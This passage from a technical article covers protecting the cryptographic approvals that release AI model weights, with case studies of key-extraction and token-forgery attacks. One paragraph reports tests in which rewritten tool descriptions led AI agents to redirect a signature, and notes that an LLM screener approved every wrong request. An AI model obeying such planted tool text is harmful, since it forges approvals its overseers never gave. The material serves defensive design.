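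An offline root key limits the damage from a stolen signing key. The company keeps the root in a module with no network connection and uses it a few times a year to sign certificates for working keys, each valid for perhaps a month. The 40 servers store only the root's public key, so the company can replace a working key without changing them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy for AMD's processors. AMD keeps its root key in HSMs and uses it only to sign a key for each processor family, which then signs certificates for individual chips. This kind of hierarchy requires a formal procedure for each use of the root and depends on accurate clocks. The company must also decide what happens when a server restarts after the certificate behind its token has expired. It can have the approvers renew the token, or accept a trusted timestamp as proof that the signature dates from the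 certificate's valid period.

Sigstore users don't need long-lived signing keys. A person or an automated job creates a temporary key pair and logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's single sign-on. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity and is valid for about ten minutes. The signer discards the private key after use. The gate checks for an approved identity and identity provider instead of a particular key.

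This works well for the many jobs that train and test models, because each can sign its own results without the company distributing and guarding hundreds of keys. But an attacker who takes over an approved account or job can immediately obtain a valid certificate, and the identity provider can also create signers. The public service also publishes signers' identities in its transparency log, though a company can run its own instance.

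For the company in the example, Sigstore is a sensible way to sign claims about training and evaluation. Final approvals are rare and have greater consequences, so they justify an HSM and, if staff can manage the procedure, an offline root. The root can protect working keys held in a dedicated module or a cloud service.

### Requiring three of five approvers

A quorum can authorise the use of one complete key. In some dedicated modules, each approver has a smart card or login, and the module checks that three have approved. In simpler systems, the signing service counts the approvals and then uses its own login, so someone who takes over the service can sign without any approvals. A quorum enforced by the module also needs to be configured to apply to each signature. If it applies only to unlocking the key, three people may unlock it for approval 118 and leave it available for whatever request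 comes next.

In a threshold signature scheme, no complete key exists. Each approver's device holds a share, and three devices cooperate to produce one signature. Many such schemes build on Shamir's secret sharing, which treats the private key *s* as the constant term of a polynomial. With random numbers *a* and *b*, and all arithmetic modulo a large prime, the polynomial for a quorum of three is:

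*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*<sup>2</sup>

Approver *i* holds the share *s*<sub>i</sub> = *f*(*i*). Three points determine the polynomial and therefore *s*, while two give no information about it. For approvers 1, 2 and 3, the formula works out as:

*s* = 3*s*<sub>1</sub> − 3*s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub>

Combining the shares on one machine would expose *s* there. Schnorr signatures, a family that includes Ed25519, make this unnecessary because they use the key only in a sum. An ordinary Schnorr signer picks a secret random number *k*, derives a public value from it and computes *z* = *k* + *cs*, where *c* is a hash of that public value, the public key and the message. In the threshold version, each approver picks a separate *k*<sub>i</sub>, and the three combine their public values to compute *c*. They then return:

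*z*<sub>1</sub> = *k*<sub>1</sub> + 3*cs*<sub>1</sub>

*z*<sub>2</sub> = *k*<sub>2</sub> − 3*cs*<sub>2</sub>

*z*<sub>3</sub> = *k*<sub>3</sub> + *cs*<sub>3</sub>

The sum is (*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> + *k*<sub>3</sub>) + *cs*, which has the form of an ordinary signature, and nobody has revealed a share. Real protocols such as FROST add steps that stop a dishonest participant from combining several signing sessions into a forgery. The approvers can also create their shares jointly, so that no machine ever holds *s*.

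Threshold signing removes the single module that a thief or administrator could target. But the approvers' devices have to exchange messages for every signature, and fewer HSMs support the protocols. The finished signature also doesn't show which three people took part. A company that wants that record can give each approver an ordinary key and have the gate require valid signatures from three of five listed approvers. This is easier to build and audit, and the extra signatures add almost nothing to the size of a release with 140 GB of weights.

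The choice of three can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose an attacker compromises each approver's credential independently with probability 5%. The probability of compromising at least three is:

10(0.05)<sup>3</sup>(0.95)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.05)<sup>4</sup>(0.95) + (0.05)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single approver. If each approver is independently absent 10% of the time, a similar calculation gives a 99.1% chance that at least three are available.

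| Quorum | Attacker obtains a quorum | Quorum is available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |

A quorum of four would protect better against theft but would delay about one release in twelve. These delays would pressure the company to use an emergency override, which may be easier to abuse than the normal route.

These figures depend heavily on the approvers being independent, which they rarely are within one company. They often use the same laptops, device-management software, single sign-on and approval page. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising all five credentials through one of these shared tools, the overall risk rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the earlier figure. Adding approvers barely helps, because the shared tool accounts for most of the risk. An outage of the sign-on service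 would also make all five approvers unavailable at once.

The company gains more by separating the approvers' tools. At least some approvers should hold their credentials on separate hardware tokens, work under different administrators, and check the root digest with a program that the pipeline team did not supply.

### Choosing a signature algorithm

RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 are sound choices against today's computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, and its owner could then forge approvals without extracting anything from the HSM. This attack isn't possible until such a computer exists, but a public key built into server firmware may stay there for years, so the company should either be able to replace it or choose an algorithm that resists quantum attacks.

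ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is the most practical general choice. It relies on mathematical problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Like ECDSA, it can sign repeatedly with one key without a record of earlier signatures. A signature at its middle security level takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but the difference hardly matters for a release token. ML-DSA signing is harder to split among approvers because the algorithm discards some candidate signatures to avoid leaking the key. Having three approvers sign separately avoids that difficulty, and their signatures take about 10 KB in total.

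An implementation of ML-DSA can still leak its key through side channels. Saarinen, of the cryptography company PQShield, discusses how to apply existing side-channel tests to modules that run lattice-based algorithms such as ML-DSA, and notes that these tests rely on an older method of assessing leakage. Buyers should ask whether the laboratory tested the ML-DSA implementation specifically. During the transition, a company can put both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA signature on every token and have the gate require both, so that a flaw in one algorithm or its code is not enough to forge an approval.

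LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer than lattices. Each key is a tree of one-time keys, and the signer must never use a one-time key twice. A tree of height 10 provides 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 signatures, enough for one approval every working day for about four years. These schemes are called stateful because the signer keeps a counter of the next unused key.

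A one-time key is a set of secret values. The signer hashes each value repeatedly to make a chain, and the signature reveals one value from each chain, at a position set by the message. Anyone can hash forward from a revealed value but not backward, and a checksum ensures that a different message needs an earlier value on at least one chain. If the same key signs two messages, an attacker can take the earlier of the two revealed values on each chain and may be able to assemble a valid signature on a third message.

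Restoring an old backup can cause this. Suppose the signer has used one-time keys up to number 118 when its module fails, and the operator restores a copy from last month whose counter stands at 112. The next approval reuses key 112 on a different token. Someone who collects both tokens may be able to forge an approval without stealing a key or breaking into any system. This differs from rolling back the gate's counter, which permits replay.

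NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS forbid exporting the private key from the module, which rules out ordinary encrypted backups. The company can instead create separate trees in two modules and keep one as a spare. LMS and XMSS suit an offline root key that signs a few certificates a year under close supervision. ML-DSA is safer for a signing service that several people operate and may have to restore quickly, because it has no counter that restoring an old backup could set back.

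## How approvals are forged although the key is protected

A hardware security module keeps attackers from copying the signing key, but they can still obtain approvals that nobody meant to give. They might get the approvers to sign the wrong release, calculate the key from something the module reveals, or find a gate that accepts signatures it should reject.

### When approvers sign the wrong release

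The module cannot interpret the bytes it signs. An approver who sees only a digest cannot judge the model either, because the digest of a safe model looks as random as that of a model with a backdoor. If someone alters the files before the team computes the digest, the approvers produce a genuine signature and the gate accepts it.

Intruders used a gap of this kind at SolarWinds, which makes the network-management software Orion. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds traced the first compromise of its development environment to 4 September 2019. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program the intruders placed on a build server, a machine that compiles source code into the finished product. Whenever the server began to build Orion, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. It restored the original when the build ended, so developers who read the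 source before or after saw nothing unusual. The intruders also took precautions against failed builds and compiler warnings, which might have led developers to investigate.

If a company signs its software after compiling it, the signature also covers a backdoor like this one, so an attacker who controls the build does not need the signing key. The Hacker News (2021) did report preliminary evidence that the intruders had also compromised SolarWinds' code-signing systems as early as October 2019.

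The same could happen to a model release on the machine that quantises the weights or builds the container image. To detect it, a second team can repeat the step on machines with different administrators and compare digests. If an attacker controls only one build server, the digests differ. The comparison works only if identical inputs produce identical bytes, so the teams must first fix the library versions and remove timestamps.

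Training is rarely repeatable in this way. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. A second run would also cost as much as the first. The early signature that CoSAI recommends can expose later changes to the weights, but it does not help if the attacker controls the training job.

The approvers should also compute the root digest on machines outside the pipeline and compare it with the one in the evaluators' signed report. Otherwise a compromised approval page could display the digest of GPT-6.2 while submitting GPT-6.1 for signature. Downloading 140 GB at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, so the approvers may prefer to run the check on separate servers close to the storage. The check can't detect changes made before the evaluators tested the model, because the evaluators and approvers would compute the same digest.

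The signing service can make the same comparison. It fetches the files, recomputes the root digest and refuses any request that does not match. It should also delete a registered digest once it has signed the approval. Sambrook and Sovio similarly allow only one registered document per session, because an attacker could later substitute a document whose old entry was still on the list. They cite a 2025 flaw in a code editor that asked users to approve a configuration once and afterwards recognised it by name. An attacker could change the configuration after the approval, and the editor would still trust it.

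Their tests also covered an attacker who rewrites the descriptions of the tools available to an AI agent. Without their checks, the rewritten descriptions redirected the signature in all nine trials on one model, eight of nine on another and none on a third. With a registered digest, the attack never succeeded. When no digest was available, the language model that screens requests approved every wrong request, and the software then stopped each one by referring it to a person. Referral counted as a successful defence, so the trials do not show whether a busy approver would have noticed the substitute.

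### ROCA: calculating the private key from the public key

In October 2017, CRoCS, a research centre at Masaryk University, published *Public disclosure*, which describes a flaw, later known as ROCA, in a software library from the chip maker Infineon. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, *N* = *pq*, and anyone who can find *p* and *q* can calculate the private key. Finding them is normally infeasible, but the library chose primes with a particular structure that made the search much shorter.

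The attacker needs only the public key, which a release gate copies to every server. CRoCS estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take about 141 processor-years, or roughly five days on 10,000 processors, and cost $20,000 to $40,000 in 2017, a modest sum for the ability to approve any model. The affected chips went into smartcards, TPMs and other companies' security devices from at least 2012. Some of these devices were certified under FIPS 140-2 or Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher.

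A forgery made this way leaves no entry in the module's log, because the attacker never contacts the module. The only sign is an approval at the gate that the signing service has no record of issuing. The key's weakness is easier to find. CRoCS released programs that recognise a vulnerable public key from its structure, and a company can run one of them before it adds a key to the gate's list of permitted signers.

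An owner can install the manufacturer's update and generate a new key, replace the device, or use elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. CRoCS also suggested generating the RSA key elsewhere and importing it, because it knew of no flaw in how the devices used keys. For a release gate, switching to elliptic-curve keys is better, because importing a key brings back the risk that a copy survives on the machine that generated it. The company must always remove the old public key from the gate, or the attacker can go on forging approvals that the gate accepts.

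### EUCLEAK and the physical security of modules

Owners who moved to elliptic curves on the same chips may have run into another flaw in Infineon's library. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on its implementation of ECDSA. For each signature, ECDSA picks a fresh secret number *k* and derives a public value *u* from it. With private key *x* and message hash *h*, the main part of the signature is:

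*v* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *ux*)

All arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to obtain the private key:

*x* = (*vk* − *h*)*u*<sup>−1</sup>

The time the library took to invert a number depended on the number, and an attacker could learn enough about that time from the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the key. The attack requires physical access and expensive equipment, but only a few minutes of measurements. NinjaLab demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small security key for logging in. It concluded that every Infineon security chip running the library was vulnerable, including TPMs, though it had not tried the attack on all the products that contain these chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

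Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists the YubiKey 5 series before firmware 5.7 and the YubiHSM 2 before version 2.4.0 as affected. Attacking the YubiHSM 2 also requires a login with permission to use the target key. That login already lets the attacker request signatures, but a copied key keeps working after the company revokes the login. If the owner replaced Yubico's attestation key with their own elliptic-curve key, the attacker could copy that too and certify that a key created elsewhere came from the module.

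Yubico rated the severity of EUCLEAK as moderate because the attack requires physical possession of the device and specialised equipment. But Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks with equipment built in its own laboratory.

Yubico advises owners of affected signing devices to use RSA or Ed25519 keys instead. Ed25519 only adds *k* to another number, so it never inverts *k*. YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so an owner who cannot change the algorithm has to replace the device. A device that an approver carries is at more risk than a module in a locked room, and the company should remove a lost device's key from the gate's list at once.

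A quorum helps only if one flaw cannot expose enough approvers' keys to meet it. In the example of five approvers, two could use devices with one manufacturer's cryptographic library, two could use devices with a second manufacturer's, and one could use a device with a third's. A flaw in any one library would then expose at most two keys, and the gate requires three. The company has to ask which library each device contains, because ROCA and EUCLEAK both affected products sold under names other than the library manufacturer's.

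Locks and seals can also fail. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) describes a flaw in several of Entrust's nShield modules. Someone next to the device could get past the tamper label, open the case without leaving evidence and gain debug access to the board that manages the chassis. An inspector who relies on an intact label would miss the intrusion, although such access is not the same as reading a signing key. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693* lists versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 as fixed. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) tells customers to install the update and notes that keeping the device in a physically protected room greatly reduces the risk.

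### Weak PKCS#11 configurations

An attacker who has a session with a module may be able to extract the key through the PKCS#11 interface. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Focardi, 2010) describes tests of 17 commercial devices with Tookan, a tool that builds a model of a device and searches the model for sequences of permitted commands that reveal a key. Nine devices were vulnerable. The other eight had severely restricted functions, which may be the main reason they were safe.

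The researchers' group, Secgroup, lists several kinds of fault. Some are plain violations of the rules, such as a device that lets a program read a key marked as non-extractable or remove the mark. Others arise because one key has two roles. If a key may encrypt other keys for backup and may also decrypt ordinary data, a program can use it to encrypt a protected key and then decrypt the result, which exposes the protected key. Each command is allowed by itself, so the module carries out both.

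A signing service never needs to export a key or change its attributes, so any such command in the module's log is a warning sign. The company should deny the service's login those commands and allow no key to have both roles. It should also test a new module with a worthless key, since an attribute offers no protection if the device ignores it. The devices in the study are old, and the nine failures are weak evidence of what proportion of modules on sale today are faulty. Focardi describes a secure configuration that needs no new cryptographic mechanisms, but the team implemented it in a software simulator, not a commercial device.

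### A valid signature from the wrong key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The group used the key to forge login tokens, which the mail service uses to identify users.

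A consumer key should not have given access to company and government accounts. But Microsoft had set up a common service that listed the active keys for both consumer and enterprise accounts, and had not adequately updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. The mail service found a valid signature from a key on the list and let the group in.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of the theft, but in March 2024 it still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The case therefore offers little guidance on protecting a key, but the verification error is clear. The Board concluded that without this error, the intrusion would not have reached any enterprise customer.

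The company in the example could make the same mistake. It has keys for training claims, evaluation reports, internal research approvals and production approvals, and a programmer might put all the public keys in one list. An intruder with the research key could then release a model to the public. The gate should accept a message *M* with signature *σ* from public key *P* only if both of these conditions hold:

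Verify(*P*, *M*, *σ*) = true

(*P*, purpose, environment) is on the list of permitted signers

The gate must take the purpose and environment from its own settings. If it takes them from the message, the attacker can choose them.

The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a rule to flag unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated anyway. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the tokens came from outside its identity system. Its standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than the published date.

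The Board recommended practices that at least one large cloud provider already used. Several apply directly to a release gate:

| Practice | What happened at Microsoft | Equivalent for a release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Record every token at issue and check the record at use | The service accepted tokens that Microsoft never issued | The gate looks up each approval in the signing service's records |
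| Replace keys often and automatically | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Certificates for working keys expire after about a month |
| Limit what each key can sign | One key covered all consumer accounts and, through the flaw, enterprise accounts | Research and production approvals need different keys |
| Use one verification library | Different systems checked tokens with different libraries | All 40 servers run the same checking program |
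| Put private data in genuine tokens | No alert for tokens that departed from Microsoft's own method | A token without the expected value raises an alarm |

Looking up each approval is the strongest of these defences against a forger who has the key, because a valid signature is no longer enough. However, it makes the gate depend on another service, which is a problem during an outage. The Board regards private data in tokens only as an early warning, since an attacker may notice and copy it. A single shared library is easier to repair, but an error in it affects every server.

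Key replacement has to be routine and safe, or people stop doing it. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a large outage. Nothing alerted its staff to the age of the keys still in use.

### Algorithm confusion and ambiguous messages

Some token formats include a field that names the signature algorithm. If the gate uses whatever algorithm that field names, the attacker can choose how the gate checks the token. In 2015, several libraries for JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login tokens, had this fault. When a program was set up to check RSA signatures but a token named HMAC instead, the library used the RSA public key as the HMAC shared secret. Public keys are not secret, so anyone could compute a tag that the library accepted. Some libraries also accepted unsigned tokens that named no algorithm.

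The remedy is to store the algorithm with the key. The gate's list might specify that a key signs production approvals with Ed25519, and the gate would then reject any other use of that key, whatever the token specifies. The gate should also log the key and algorithm of every token it accepts or rejects, because an unusual combination may be the only sign of an attempted forgery.

Confusion can also arise when two different messages are encoded as the same bytes. Suppose a token consists of the environment name followed directly by the approval number. Approval 18 for environment "research1" and approval 118 for environment "research" both become "research118", so a signature on one is valid for the other.

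The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which OpenSSF Model Signing uses, prevents this with a pre-authentication encoding. Before signing, it combines the message's type and body with their lengths:

PAE(*type*, *body*) = "DSSEv1" + len(*type*) + *type* + len(*body*) + *body*

A space separates the parts, and the lengths are in bytes. The lengths show where the type ends and the body begins, so two different pairs of type and body cannot produce the same bytes. The signature also covers the type, so if the company gives evaluation reports and approval tokens different types, nobody can present a signed report as an approval. The envelope does not name an algorithm, and its optional key identifier is only a hint that the gate must not rely on.

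The body of a DSSE message can still be ambiguous. If it contains the environment field twice, the signing service might read "research" from the first and the gate might read "production" from the second. Both programs should reject repeated or unknown fields, and the gate should parse exactly the bytes whose signature it has verified. The DSSE type also can't distinguish reports from approvals if the company stores both as in-toto statements, because both then have the same type. Using a separate key for each purpose still prevents the gate from accepting an evaluator's signature as a release approval.

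### Transparency logs

A private database of issued approvals can reveal a forgery, but its administrator can add a false entry or delete a real one. A transparency log, such as the one Sigstore keeps, makes such changes detectable. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one without leaving evidence.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for weights. With four entries, *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L*<sub>4</sub>, the tree is:

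*a* = *H*(*L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>)

*b* = *H*(*L*<sub>3</sub>, *L*<sub>4</sub>)

*root* = *H*(*a*, *b*)

The operator signs the root. To prove that *L*<sub>3</sub> is in the log, the operator supplies *L*<sub>4</sub> and *a*, from which anyone can recompute the root. This inclusion proof stays short as the log grows. For a log of about a million entries, it takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof uses digests from the same tree to show that the log behind a newer root still contains all the entries behind an older one, in the same order.

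If the gate requires an inclusion proof with every approval, an attacker must put a forged approval in the log before using it. The company can then compare the log with the approvers' own records and find an approval that none of them gave. This works whether the attacker broke the key, copied it or tricked the signing service. It would not expose a backdoor like the one at SolarWinds, because the approvers would recognise the entry as their own. The log would still show afterwards which releases the company signed while the build server was compromised.

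The log does not prevent the forgery, since it accepts any properly signed entry. If a monitoring program checks the log every hour, an unapproved model could answer users for most of that hour. The company can have the gate wait, perhaps 30 minutes, after the entry is logged before loading the model, so that someone can object, but urgent repairs would have to wait just as long.

The log also needs a monitor that alerts each approver to every entry that uses their name or key, through a channel that the pipeline administrator does not control. The company must also keep the records for a long time. The Board recommends keeping logs of key use while a key is active and for at least two years after it expires.

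A dishonest operator can still show the gate a log that contains the forged approval and show the monitor one without it. Each log would pass its own checks, but their roots would differ, so the monitor should collect the signed roots that the 40 servers have accepted and check them against its own copy of the log. The gate can also require signatures on each root from several independent witnesses, who sign only after verifying that it extends the last root they saw. The operator would then have to deceive or recruit enough witnesses before the gate would accept the false log.

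## Designing an approval that works only once

A signature check, Verify(*P*, *M*, *σ*), uses only the public key, the message and the signature, none of which changes after the approvers sign. Approval 112 therefore still verifies even though the company has withdrawn its model, just as Modelstamp accepted an old signed pair in Dhekne's tests. To reject such a token, the gate has to compare it with something that does change, such as the time or its own record of past approvals.

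### The fields of the token

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for AI agents. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action, such as writing a particular file to cloud storage, and a local gate accepts the pass once. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) similarly requires signed instructions to have a unique identifier, a strict expiry time and domain separation (a label that ties the signature to one purpose). A token for model releases needs these fields and several more.

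| Field | Content in approval 118 | Reuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose label | "Model approval, version 1" | Presenting a signed test report as an approval |
| Root digest *r* | Digest of the manifest | Releasing different files |
| Evaluation digest *e* | Digest of the test report | Pairing the approval with another report |
| Policy digest *q* | Digest of the release policy | Using an approval given under old rules |
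| Environment | Production | Using the approval in another environment |
| Permitted hosts | The 40 servers | Extending the release to other servers |
| State digest | The gate's state after approval 117 | Using the token at a gate with a different history |
| Sequence number | 118 | Presenting the token after the gate has passed 118 |
| Start time | Monday, 09:00 | Launching early |
| Expiry time | Tuesday, 09:00 | Keeping an unused approval for months |
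| Signing-key identifier | The production key | Presenting the same text with another key's signature |

The signature must cover every field. If the sequence number were outside the signed part, an attacker could change 112 to 118 and the signature would still verify. Similarly, *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) notes that an attacker could present an old proof with a fresh nonce unless the proof covers the nonce.

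Every field should also be mandatory. One programmer might treat a missing list of hosts as "no hosts" and another as "any host", and the second reading would turn a limited approval into a general one.

### Checking the token and recording its use

The gate checks approval 118 in this order:

1. It verifies the signature with a key that its own list permits for production approvals, and checks that the token names the same key.
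2. It compares the purpose label, environment, host and policy digest with its own settings.
3. It hashes the files and compares the result with *r*.
4. It locks its record of past approvals. It then checks the start and expiry times, compares the token's state digest with the one on record, and checks that the number is one more than the last.
5. It writes the new number, the new state and a receipt for the decision, and saves all three as a single database transaction.
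6. It loads the model.

Hashing comes before the lock because hashing 140 GB can take minutes, and no other approval could proceed while the lock was held. After hashing, the files must stay unchanged until the model has loaded.

The gate needs the lock because two copies of a token may arrive together, for example when a deployment job gets no reply and tries again. If the gate read its record in one operation and updated it in another, it could read 117 as the last number for both copies and let both pass. The transaction makes the second copy wait until the last number is 118, so the gate rejects it.

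Wang's gate also works this way. Inside one transaction, it reads its stored state, verifies the pass, marks the pass's nonce as used and writes a receipt. It takes the record of earlier use from its own database and ignores any that the caller supplies. The gate allows the action only after the database has saved the changes.

The gate saves its record before loading the model, so a crash between the two steps leaves the approval used up and the model not running. If it loaded the model first, a crash could leave the model running and the approval unused, and someone could present the approval again. The first failure is safer, and the gate can recover from it by reading the receipt and loading the model.

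The receipt also lets a server restart without needing three approvers again. The server has to reload its current model, perhaps weeks after the token expired, and the gate can compare the files with the root digest in the latest receipt. The token's expiry time is then a deadline for accepting the release, and the company can add another field if it wants to limit how long the model may run.

The program that loads the model must be able to verify that the receipt came from the gate. In Wang's prototype, the service that carries out the action checks only that the receipt matches the pass. Anyone with the service's login could write a matching receipt without going through the gate, so Wang limits the prototype to trusted callers. To prevent this, a release gate can sign its receipts or run in the same protected program as the loader.

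### Linking each approval to the one before

The state digest summarises every approval the gate has accepted. Let *s*<sub>n</sub> be the state of the gate while it waits for approval *n*, and let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the signed contents of that approval. After accepting it, the gate computes:

*s*<sub>n+1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>n</sub> ‖ *T*<sub>n</sub>)

The symbol ‖ means that the gate joins the two values end to end. The state has a fixed length, so the token always starts at the same position.

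When the gate accepts approval 117, its state becomes:

*s*<sub>118</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>117</sub> ‖ *T*<sub>117</sub>)

The signing service has a copy of every token it issued, so it can compute the same value and put it in approval 118. The gate finds that the two match, accepts the approval and moves on to:

*s*<sub>119</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>118</sub> ‖ *T*<sub>118</sub>)

If someone now sends approval 118 again, the gate refuses it because the token contains *s*<sub>118</sub> but the gate holds *s*<sub>119</sub>, and because the approval number is wrong.

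If someone sends approval 118 to the research environment instead, the environment field does not match. The state should not match either, because each environment starts from its own random value and has accepted different approvals. But if an engineer built the research server by copying a production server's disk, the copy has the same history, so the state gives no protection. The gate then relies on the environment and host fields.

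Two approvals could both have the number 118 if the company runs a signing service at each of two sites and the connection between them fails. Both tokens contain *s*<sub>118</sub>, and the gate accepts whichever arrives first. The gate's new state depends on that token's contents, so the other token no longer matches it. The approvers then have to decide whether they still want the second release and, if so, approve it again as number 119. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends allocating numbers in a single place, because collisions can happen by accident when several senders work at once, and attackers can make them more frequent.

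If half of the 40 servers accept one version of approval 118 and half accept the other, a plain counter doesn't reveal the split, because every server has reached 118 and will accept 119. With the state chain, approval 119 fits only one of the two histories, and the 20 servers with the other history reject it. Similarly, if a thief with the signing key gives one server a false approval 118, that server will reject the genuine 118 and everything after it, which should prompt somebody to investigate.

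The hash chain must cover the token's contents but not its signatures. Any three of the five approvers may sign, and ECDSA allows more than one valid signature for the same message. If the hash included the signatures, two servers could accept the same approval and still end up with different states.

A match shows only that the token agrees with the gate's record. Wang warns that a stored digest and a pass can agree while both are out of date. If someone restores a copy of the gate's record from before approval 118, the old token matches again, so the company has to store the record where nobody can revert it to an earlier version.

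### Choosing a rule for the numbers

A gate can accept any number higher than the last, or only the next one. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, uses both rules. Its client, the program that fetches updates, keeps signed files that describe what it may install. A new version of the root file, which lists the trusted keys, must have a number exactly one higher than the last. A new timestamp file, which points to the latest release information, can have any higher number.

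If a gate accepts any number higher than the last, a server that was off when approval 118 arrived can go straight to 119. However, an attacker who briefly controls the signing key can issue an approval with an enormous number. If the gate stores the number in 64 bits and accepts 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, no higher number exists, and it will reject every later approval. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. A TUF client recovers by deleting its stored timestamp file when the root file replaces the timestamp key, so the numbering can restart. A gate that keeps its number in hardware that can only count upward can't reset it and would need a new counter.

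Some systems use the date as the number. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, requires each firmware update to have a higher number than the last and allows that number to be a timestamp. Nobody then has to keep track of the last number. But if the signer's clock is wrongly set to 2036 for a single approval, the gate will refuse correctly dated approvals until then.

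Requiring each approval to have exactly the next number prevents such jumps and exposes gaps. If approval 119 arrives at a server that last accepted 117, the server can report that 118 is missing. But it can't accept 119 until it has 118, so one lost approval can stall it.

A release gate that has missed an approval can catch up the way a TUF client does. A client with an old root file downloads each later version in turn and checks every link, but it checks the expiry date of only the last version. Similarly, a gate that missed approval 118 reads it, verifies its signature, environment, number and state, and updates its chain without loading the model. It then applies the full set of checks to 119. An approval that expired unused causes no trouble either, because the servers still add it to the chain.

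For releases, the exact rule is better. TUF's timestamp file changes often, so clients routinely miss versions, but a company that approves one model each working day produces only about 20 tokens a month, which a server can process in moments. The state chain requires the exact rule anyway, since a server cannot compute *s*<sub>119</sub> without approval 118. The company needs to keep every token where the servers can fetch it, and the signing service must never give two tokens the same number.

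### Forty servers with separate records

If each of the 40 servers has its own record, each will accept approval 118 once. The company wants this for an ordinary release. One decision by the approvers puts the same model on every server, and no server has to contact a central database before it can load the model.

Accepting the same approval more than once is a mistake if the approvers meant to allow a single use. Wang gives the example of two regional databases that each accept a copy of the same pass. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation gateway for AI agents, warns that a gateway running as several processes without a shared store "would accept replays it believes it is rejecting". Each process can pass its own replay test even though the system as a whole accepts replays.

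A list of permitted hosts is usually enough to prevent this. For a trial on two servers, the approvers list only those two. The other 38 add the token to their chains so that approval 119 can be added after it, but they keep running their current model.

The company needs a shared record only when it must limit the total number of uses and cannot name the servers in advance, as when an approval allows any two of the 40. The record must accept or refuse each request in one indivisible operation. Wang's database is unsuitable because all the processes that use it must run on the same machine. A networked database would work, but no server could load a newly approved model while the database was down.

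Under either arrangement, a newly installed gate has an empty record, so it cannot tell whether approval 112 is old. If the gate accepts any higher number, only the expiry time and the policy digest can prevent a replay. The installer should therefore give each new gate a signed copy of the current number and state, or have it work through the whole chain before it loads anything.

### Two tokens for one decision

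A gate may enforce single use correctly and still release a model more often than the approvers intended. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay. In its main example, someone obtains a fresh token for a permission that an earlier token already used up. The new token has a new identifier, so a list of used tokens does not catch it. An AI agent can cause this without any attacker, for instance by asking again when it receives no reply.

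Suppose three approvers agree to release a model and the signing service issues approval 118. A week later, the company withdraws the model and releases another under approval 119. A deployment agent then finds the original request, still marked as unfinished, and submits it again with the same three approvals. If the service issues approval 120, every server will accept it because it has a valid signature, the right state and the next number, and the withdrawn model will return to production.

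The fault is in the signing service, so it should be fixed there. Each decision by the approvers needs its own identifier, which they sign along with the root digest. The service records that identifier as used in the same transaction that allocates the number. If the request comes in again, the service returns the token it has already issued. Wang's approval service does this, and returns an error if a different request uses the same identifier. The service should also keep a list of the root digests of withdrawn models and refuse to sign for them.

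### Timestamps, nonces and epochs

Checking the number and the state does not stop someone from using a token late. If a thief hides approval 118 for three months and the company approves nothing else, 118 is still the next number in sequence, so the gate will accept the token. The gate must therefore also check the approval's age.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; IETF RFC 9334) sets out three ways to judge this. It deals with evidence about a machine's state, but the same methods work for approvals.

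**Timestamps.** The signer writes the time into the message, and the receiver compares it with its own clock. If the two clocks may differ by up to *δ*, the gate accepts an approval when:

*start* − *δ* ≤ *now* ≤ *expiry* + *δ*

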